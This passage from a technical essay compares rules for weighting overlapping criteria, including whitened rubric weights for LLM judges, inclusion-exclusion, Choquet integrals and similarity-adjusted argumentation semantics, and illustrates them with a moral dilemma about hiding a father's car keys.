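A third approach estimates overlap from scores instead of wording. If two items' scores rise and fall together across many cases, each gets less weight. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method for building rubrics. A language model reads a question and eight sample answers and proposes criteria. Whenever more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model writes two finer ones. Filters reject criteria that overlap with existing ones or favour a weaker model's answers, and the process stops after 15 rejections.

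RRD then weights the surviving criteria. In its theory, each criterion is a noisy signal of which answer is better. Let $\mu$ list how informative the criteria are, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of their errors, which records how much each one varies and how far each pair varies together. Good weights $w$ make the signal large compared with the noise:

$$\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}$$

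Without labelled answers, $\mu$ is unknown. Shen and colleagues therefore transform the scores so that they have equal variance and no correlation, a step that statisticians call whitening, and weight the transformed scores equally. Their appendix states the resulting weights as

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

#### How much it discounts copies

This formula discounts copies only in part. Take $k$ items with a variance of 1, a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, and no correlation with anything else. (Here $\rho$ is a correlation, no longer a distance.) Each row of their covariance matrix adds up to $1 + (k-1)\rho$, so

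$$\Sigma\,\mathbf{1} = [1 + (k-1)\rho]\,\mathbf{1}$$

Multiplying the column of ones by $\Sigma$ only rescales it, and multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ rescales it by one over the square root of the same factor. Each item therefore has a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$, and the group's total weight is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

As the correlation $\rho$ among $k$ items approaches 1, their combined weight approaches $\sqrt{k}$. An unrelated item with a variance of 1 keeps a weight of 1, so four near-perfect copies count as two considerations and 100 count as ten.

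The reason is an assumption in the proof, which treats the criteria as equally informative after whitening. Copies break that assumption. If all the criteria are equally informative before whitening, the weights that maximise the ratio are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, and the group's total becomes

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This tends to 1, as it should for exact copies. The same formula gives the number of independent estimates that a set of correlated estimates is equivalent to.

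The table applies both formulas to the car-keys list, treating the three autonomy items as equally correlated with one another and unrelated to safety.

| Correlation | Autonomy's weight, $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ | Verdict score | Autonomy's weight, $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | -0.60 | 3.00 | -0.60 |
| 0.6 | 2.02 | -0.11 | 1.36 | +0.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.79 | 0.00 | 1.07 | +0.36 |
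| Approaching 1 | 1.73 | +0.03 | 1.00 | +0.40 |

Whitening changes the verdict only when the correlation is above about 0.89, and even then the margin is very small. A fourth near-perfect copy with a score of -0.5 would change the verdict back, since the group's weight would be 2 and the total would be -0.1.

$\Sigma^{-1}$ can give an item a negative weight when items overlap unevenly. Suppose a list has the father's safety, the pedestrians' safety and a vaguer item, road safety. Road safety has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ weights are 1.43 for each specific item and -0.71 for road safety, so a road safety score in favour of hiding the keys would count against hiding them. Whitening gives weights of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.36, which is close to what a sensible person might choose.

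#### Where the covariance comes from

Estimating a covariance matrix requires scoring the same items across many acts, because one act gives each item only one score. This works better with a fixed list of considerations than with Kaleido, which writes a new list for each act. If there are fewer acts than items, the estimated matrix has no inverse, and the developer has to add assumptions before using either formula.

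Close copies are also the hardest case to estimate. Shen and colleagues' bound on the error in $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ grows as the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ shrinks. For a group of items that all have the same pairwise correlation $\rho$, that eigenvalue is $1-\rho$, so raising $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about 32 times as large for the same error in $\Sigma$.

Even a perfect estimate would measure correlation, which doesn't show that two considerations are redundant. The discount would reduce the weight of both dishonesty and distress, even for someone who also objects to lies that upset nobody. It would also depend on the sample of acts. A sample with many such lies would weaken the correlation and give both considerations more weight in every later verdict.

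### Evidence from rubrics

Shen and colleagues tested the weights on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 pairs labelled with human preferences. The figures give the percentage of pairs in which the better answer scored higher. The three RRD rows differ only in their weights.

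| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| RRD, uniform weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, model-assigned weights | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Whitening scored highest in all four columns, though most of the improvement on JudgeBench with GPT-4o came from the better rubric itself. Whitening beat model-assigned weights there by 0.9 points, or about three pairs out of 350. The similar lead on PPE is more convincing because PPE is much larger.

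RRD had also removed many repeats before it set any weights. Its overlap filter prompts the model to reject a criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning. Some repeats still got through. One sample rubric, for an email selling website optimisation, has 30 criteria, including two about better search rankings and two about tailoring the email to the recipient's business.

The best sign that whitening helps with repetition comes from a test in which Shen and colleagues let the search run longer, stopping after 20 rejections instead of 15. Accuracy with GPT-4o on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with uniform weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitening. They attribute the difference to correlated criteria in the longer search. That is plausible, but the results did not follow a smooth trend, since uniform weights also did worse at 10 rejections than at 5.

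#### Weights from pairwise comparisons

*Not All Criteria Matter* (October 2026) provides a more independent test. It compared several weighting methods on the same rubrics and the same yes-or-no decisions about which criteria each answer met, so only the weights differed. In its own method, a language model judges which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders. The method then looks for weights whose ratios fit these judgments, and prompts the model to reconsider if the judgments contradict each other too much.

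| Benchmark | Uniform | Model-assigned | Whitened | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

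Whitening beat uniform weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average, and pairwise importance beat them by 2.6. The comparison somewhat favours the pairwise method, because the experimenters chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark. Whitening, which allows for correlation between criteria, averaged 74.7%, about the same as the 74.5% for a simpler method in which a model sorts criteria into coarse levels of importance.

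The pairwise method does not discount clones by itself. Write $a_{ij}$ for the answer to how criterion $i$ compares with criterion $j$. It equals a fixed ratio $\alpha$ above 1 if $i$ matters more, $1/\alpha$ if $j$ does, and 1 if neither does. The weights solve

$$\sum_j a_{ij} w_j = \lambda_{\max} w_i$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers. Equally important copies have identical rows in that table, so they get identical weights. If safety and the three autonomy items all matter equally, each gets 1/4, and the verdict is the same as in a plain sum.

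Ranking safety higher doesn't change this. With $\alpha = 2$, safety and a single autonomy item get weights of 2/3 and 1/3. With three equally ranked autonomy items, safety gets 2/5 and each autonomy item gets 1/5, so autonomy's total share rises from 33% to 60%.

Any discount for duplicates comes from the prompt's instruction to treat a duplicate as less important than a specific, unique requirement. This may help with lists like the one in the opening-hours example, but it lowers a duplicate's rank regardless of how many duplicates there are. If $k$ copies all rank below safety, and no other item is involved, together they have $k/\alpha$ times its weight. At $\alpha = 2$, two copies together have the same weight as safety, and six have three times as much.

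The method also needs two model requests for each pair, or 56 for an eight-item list, before any revision. A rubric's weights can be reused for every answer to the same question, but a moral verdict system that writes a new list for each act would have to repeat the requests every time.

### Better answers and moral verdicts

These results can't show how much of the improvement came from reducing double counting. Neither study added clones to a rubric and measured the effect. Some of the improvement could have come from whitening giving more weight to criteria whose scores vary less, which it does even when criteria don't overlap. For example, if two yes-or-no criteria are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest, one that 5% of answers meet gets about 2.3 times the weight of one that half of them meet.

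The tests also depend on knowing which answer is better. If a criterion often favors the worse answer, reducing its weight makes the score more accurate. Moral considerations have a different role. The father's right is supposed to be part of what makes hiding his keys wrong, if it is wrong, and it does not become less important because it seldom predicts what most people would decide. In close cases people may also disagree about the verdict, so there is no agreed verdict to use in tuning the weights.

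These tests compare two answers, so copies of a criterion that both answers meet cancel out, which would not happen in a verdict on a single act.

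## Combining rules that subtract the overlap

Some rules divide weight among overlapping considerations before adding their scores. Others replace the plain sum with a combined weight for the group, calculated by subtracting the overlap among its members.

### Inclusion and exclusion

The simplest of these rules comes from counting. To find how many people in a room speak French or Spanish, you add the French speakers to the Spanish speakers and subtract the people who speak both, since the sum includes them twice. With a third language, anyone who speaks all three enters the sum three times and leaves it three times, once for each pair of languages, so you have to add those people back. For three considerations, the combined weight is

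$$W = w_1 + w_2 + w_3 - w_{12} - w_{13} - w_{23} + w_{123}$$

where $w_{12}$ is the weight that items 1 and 2 share, and $w_{123}$ is the weight that all three share.

In the car-keys case, the three autonomy items have weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Suppose they are nested, so that all the duty's weight lies inside the right's, and all the right's inside autonomy's. The three pairs then share 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and all three items share 0.4:

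$$1.5 - 1.3 + 0.4 = 0.6$$

The group opposes hiding the keys with a weight of 0.6, and the verdict score is +0.3.

A program that subtracted the pairwise overlaps but left out the last term would get 0.2, less than the weight of any single item. With identical copies, the same omission gives the right answer for two, zero for three, and a negative weight for four.

The rule also handles partial overlap. Suppose the duty still restates the right, but autonomy covers only 0.1 of the right's 0.5. The group's weight is then 0.6 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 1.0, and the verdict score is -0.1. Here 80% of the right's weight is new, which is above the 60% needed to reverse the verdict.

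The overlaps must be consistent with one another, and a language model that estimates them one at a time may produce inconsistent ones. For example, it might give three items a weight of 0.5 each, an overlap of 0.4 for every pair, and an overlap of 0 for all three together. The formula then gives the group a weight of 0.3, which is less than the weight of any one item. If every pair shares 0.4, all three items must share at least 0.3. A program can catch such errors by rejecting any overlaps that make a group weigh less than one of its parts.

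### The largest contribution

One of the scoring rules for merged items keeps only the strongest contribution in each group and is much easier to apply than inclusion-exclusion. Both give 0.6 for the nested items, and under the simpler rule, adding a clone never changes the result.

The rule fails when a weaker item adds something new. If 80% of the right's weight is new, the correct total is -0.1, but the largest contribution is still 0.6, so the verdict score stays at +0.3. Under this rule, the right can affect the verdict only if it outweighs autonomy.

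### The Choquet integral

Decision analysts need a rule that also works when an option only partly satisfies a criterion. When criteria are not preferentially independent, the additive theorem does not apply, and their best-known alternative to the sum is the Choquet integral. It assigns a weight to every set of criteria, not just to each criterion. These weights form a capacity, $\mu$, which means that the empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set never lowers its weight.

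A capacity can express overlap directly, by giving a pair less weight than the sum of its parts:

$$\mu(\{1,2\}) < \mu(\{1\}) + \mu(\{2\})$$

*On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) calls two criteria substitutive when together they weigh less than the sum of their separate weights. In the extreme case, either one alone weighs as much as both. A pair can also weigh more than that sum, as when an option is attractive only if it does well on both.

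Suppose the daughter scores her options from 0 to 1 on autonomy, self-determination and safety. Autonomy and self-determination overlap, and safety is separate.

| Set of criteria | Weight |
|---|---|
| Autonomy alone | 0.4 |
| Self-determination alone | 0.4 |
| Autonomy and self-determination | 0.5 |
| Safety alone | 0.5 |
| Safety and either of the others | 0.9 |
| All three | 1.0 |

One option is to take the keys but drive her father wherever he wants to go. It scores 0.5 for autonomy, 0.3 for self-determination and 0.8 for safety. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, explain the calculation by splitting an option into layers:

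1. All three scores reach 0.3, so the bottom layer is worth 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30.
2. Autonomy and safety continue to 0.5, which adds 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
3. Safety alone continues to 0.8, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The total is 0.63. In general, with the scores in order from the smallest, $x_{(1)}$, to the largest, $x_{(n)}$, and with $x_{(0)} = 0$,

$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[x_{(i)} - x_{(i-1)}\right] \mu(\{(i), \dots, (n)\})$$

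The other option is to leave him the keys and ask him to drive only in daylight. The plain sum in the table uses the single weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Option | Autonomy | Self-determination | Safety | Plain sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask him to drive only in daylight | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Take the keys and drive him | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The sum puts the daylight option first because it counts the shared part of autonomy and self-determination twice. The Choquet integral puts it second.

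The integral is closely related to inclusion and exclusion. With $a$, $s$ and $w$ for the three scores, the layers in this example always add up to

$$0.4a + 0.4s + 0.5w - 0.3\min(a, s)$$

and 0.3 is the overlap, 0.4 + 0.4 - 0.5. Decision analysts also use a multilinear model, which subtracts a product of the scores where the Choquet integral subtracts the minimum. Rodrigues and colleagues used one to help build an index of population health. The multilinear model does not cancel clones, however. If two copies of a criterion each have a full weight of 1 and a score of 0.5, the minimum gives 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 0.5, as it should, but the product gives 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.25 = 0.75.

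#### Opposing contributions

All the scores so far were positive, but a moral list has considerations on both sides, and the ordinary Choquet integral mishandles negative scores. If each autonomy item alone carries the full weight of the group, the integral gives the group its highest score. Among positive scores, that is the score of the strongest reason, but among -0.6, -0.5 and -0.4 it is -0.4, the score of the weakest objection. The verdict score becomes +0.5. Adding a trivial restatement that contributes -0.1 would shrink the whole objection to -0.1 and raise the verdict score to +0.8.

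A symmetric version, the Šipoš integral, avoids this. It combines the supporting contributions and the sizes of the opposing ones separately, then subtracts the second result from the first, which gives 0.9 - 0.6 = +0.3. Grabisch and colleagues compared four ways of extending a capacity to negative scores and found that only the Šipoš integral met all their requirements for scales where zero means neutral.

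The symmetric version does not subtract overlap between items on opposite sides. If a system labels safety as supporting an act and the right to safety as opposing it, as Kaleido did in the honking case, both count in full.

#### How many weights

A list of $n$ items has $2^n$ subsets. The empty set and the full set have fixed weights, which leaves $2^n - 2$ weights to choose. That is six for three items, 14 for four, and 254 for a typical Kaleido list of eight.

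Analysts therefore usually restrict the capacity to single items and pairs. This takes $(n^2+n)/2$ values (*RIGA*, 2023), or 36 for eight items. The full set must weigh 1, which determines one of these values. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) recommends the restriction because people then only have to judge how pairs of criteria interact.

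The restriction seriously limits how much double counting can be corrected. Because it drops the triple overlap, the true pairwise overlaps of the autonomy items would again give the group an impossible weight of 0.2, so a valid capacity has to understate them. An item's overlaps with the others cannot add up to more than its own weight. Adding this condition over all the items counts each overlap twice, so the overlaps can remove at most half of the plain sum. The three autonomy items therefore keep a weight of at least 0.75 instead of 0.6. In general, $k$ equal copies count as at least $k/2$ items, so pairwise weights can fully correct for one duplicate but not for two.

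Exact restatements cause a further difficulty. To find the weight of a set of criteria, Grabisch and colleagues would ask people to judge an imaginary option that is good on every criterion in the set and neutral on the rest. As with the additive theorem, every such option has to be conceivable, so no two criteria can be different words for the same thing. It makes more sense to merge exact restatements first and use a capacity for criteria that partly overlap.

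### Formal argumentation

Formal argumentation is a branch of AI research that represents a debate as a network of arguments that attack, and sometimes support, one another. Many of its rules then compute how strong each argument remains. One of the best known, the h-categoriser, adds up the strengths of an argument's attackers:

$$S(a) = \frac{w(a)}{1 + \sum_{b} S(b)}$$

Here $w(a)$ is the argument's initial weight, from 0 to 1, and $b$ ranges over its attackers. An argument with no attackers keeps its initial weight.

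This sum double counts overlapping attackers. If one attacker of strength 1 targets an argument of weight 1, the argument's strength falls to 0.50, and adding a copy of the attacker lowers it to 0.33. In the car-keys case, if the argument for hiding the keys has a weight of 0.9, autonomy alone lowers its strength to 0.9/1.6, or 0.56, and all three autonomy items lower it to 0.9/2.5, or 0.36. Strength never reaches zero under this rule, so a system would need a cut-off to turn strength into a verdict. With a cut-off of 0.5, adding the restatements of autonomy reverses the verdict.

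*Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) also describes a rule that uses only the strongest attacker. It gives 0.56 with or without the restatements, but it has the same fault as any largest-contribution rule.

#### Adjusting for similarity

Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues were the first to adjust such scores for partial similarity, in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* (2018). They accept that repeating an argument can be effective in a real debate, but think a scoring rule should limit its effect, for instance when someone posts the same point under several names.

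They also give a reason not to merge similar arguments. In an online debate about immortality, one person argued that nobody has lived to 150, and another that the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking because almost everyone in history has died. Somebody replied that a shrinking possibility is still a possibility. The reply weakens only the second argument, but if a program had merged the two, the reply would count against both.

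They proposed three adjustments and applied each to this debate, using similarity figures they chose for illustration. The argument under attack had a strength of 0.324 under the plain h-categoriser, and 0.394, 0.406 and 0.416 under the adjusted rules. The adjusted rules gave similar results here, but they behave very differently when the attackers are restatements.

Two later papers added further adjustments. Amgoud and David (2020), in *An Adjustment Function for Dealing with Similarities*, let similar attackers weaken one another, so they share the reduction and none drops to zero. Amgoud and David (2021), in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, split the calculation into three steps: adjust the attackers for similarity, combine them, and apply the result to their target. Most of the adjustments work as a separate first step, so a developer could apply one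 before adding scores into an ordinary verdict.

The table does this for the autonomy items, with every pair's similarity set to 1. The last column shows how many separate items $k$ copies of strength 1 would count as, where $k$ is at least 2.

| Adjustment | Method | Weight of the three items | Verdict score | $k$ copies count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adds the items | 1.50 | -0.60 | $k$ |
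| Pairwise averaging (2018) | Averages each item with every other, and reduces the result by up to half for similarity | 0.75 | +0.15 | $k/2$ |
| Grouping (2018) | Averages within groups of similar items, at several thresholds | 0.50 | +0.40 | 1 |
| Novelty (2018) | Goes from strongest to weakest and counts only what is new | 0.60 | +0.30 | 1 |
| Mutual weakening (2020) | Reduces each item according to the strength and similarity of the others | 0.93 | -0.03 | about $\sqrt{k}$ |
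| Greatest similarity (2021), strongest first | Reduces each item by its greatest similarity to an earlier one | 0.60 | +0.30 | 1 |

Mutual weakening leaves the verdict reversed, even though the system has the three items recorded as the same. Two full-strength copies keep 0.62 each, or 1.24 together. Pairwise averaging passes a test with one clone but fails with two. It can also change the scores of items that have nothing in common. Amgoud and David show it turning dissimilar attackers of 1.0 and 0.8 into two attackers of 0.9.

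The greatest-similarity rule handles clones well but can miss overlap that is spread over several items. Suppose half of road safety's weight lies in the father's safety and the other half in the pedestrians' safety. If road safety comes last, its greatest similarity to an earlier item is 0.5, so it keeps half its weight, although the other two items cover it completely. The novelty rule gives road safety no weight, because it applies inclusion and exclusion to the item's similarity with the whole set. However, this rule requires a measure of how much each item shares with sets of others, which is harder to supply than pairwise similarity.

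The order also matters when similar items differ in strength. If the weakest item came first, the greatest-similarity rule would give the autonomy group a weight of 0.40 and produce a verdict score of +0.50.

*Evaluation of Analogical Arguments by Choquet Integral* (Amgoud, 2020) replaces the sum of attackers with a Choquet integral. In one example, someone argues that a novel will be boring because an earlier book with a similar plot was. One attack is that the books sold very differently, and another is that they have different publishers. The two together have no more weight than either alone, so the weaker attack should add nothing. The argument's strength rises from 0.29 under the plain sum to 0.345 under the integral. A little more than half of that rise comes from removing the redundant attack, and the rest comes from multiplying the remaining attack by its weight of 0.8.

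#### Measuring the similarity

All these adjustments take the similarity figures as given. David, Delobelle and Mailly (2026), in *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments*, propose a way to calculate them. They use ChatGPT to translate each argument into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. They assign importance weights to the parts and compare the arguments level by level, from single terms up to whole premises and claims. Language models can supply the similarity between words, so that "house" is scored as closer to "apartment" than to "banana".

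The framework is mainly theoretical. David and colleagues set the importance weights by hand in their examples and leave automating and evaluating the translation step to later work.

To compare moral considerations, it would also need to be changed so that similarity depends almost entirely on the premises. The overall similarity is a weighted average of how similar the premises are and how similar the claims are. Every objection to hiding the keys has the same claim, that the daughter should not hide them. If premises and claims had equal weight, any two objections, including honesty and autonomy, would be at least 0.5 similar.

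Similarity is often symmetric in this research, but overlap in moral weight need not be. In the nested case, for example, autonomy contains all of the duty's weight, but the duty contains only two-thirds of autonomy's. David and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry is not always necessary.

None of these studies applies its rule to moral verdicts or to a list of considerations written by a language model. The published results are proofs and small worked examples, so it is unknown how well the rules would work in either case.

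### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Input needed | Does an exact clone change the result? | Can it express partial overlap? | Can a user read off each item's effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and exclusion | The overlap of every pair and larger set within a group | No | Yes | Only in relation to the other items |
| Largest contribution | The groups | No | No | Yes, since one item per group counts |
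| Choquet integral, all sets | $2^n - 2$ weights | No, if the weights give the clone nothing new | Yes | Only in relation to the other items and their scores |
| Choquet integral, pairs only | About $n^2/2$ weights | Not with two copies, but it does with more | Yes, up to a limit | Partly, from the single weights and pair overlaps |
| Novelty adjustment | The similarity of each item to sets of others | No | Yes | Yes, from the adjusted scores, which depend on the order |
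| Mutual weakening | The similarity of each pair | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the adjusted scores, which change with the list |

Every rule that can express partial overlap makes the separate lines harder to interpret. In the nested case, removing autonomy lowers the group's weight only from 0.6 to 0.5, and removing the right or the duty does not change it.

Al Anaissy and colleagues compare removal with another measure, the Shapley value, which averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could join the list. It divides each overlap equally among the items that share it, so autonomy gets about 0.28, the right 0.18 and the duty 0.13, which add up to 0.6 before rounding. A system could show these shares next to each consideration, but users could not tell from them what switching off an item would do, since switching off the duty would still change nothing.

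The more elaborate rules offer little for a list as short as the one in the car-keys case. Once the duty has been merged with the right it matches, only one overlap is left to estimate, and inclusion and exclusion needs a single subtraction. A full capacity is more useful when several considerations overlap in different combinations, but that is also when its weights are hardest to obtain.
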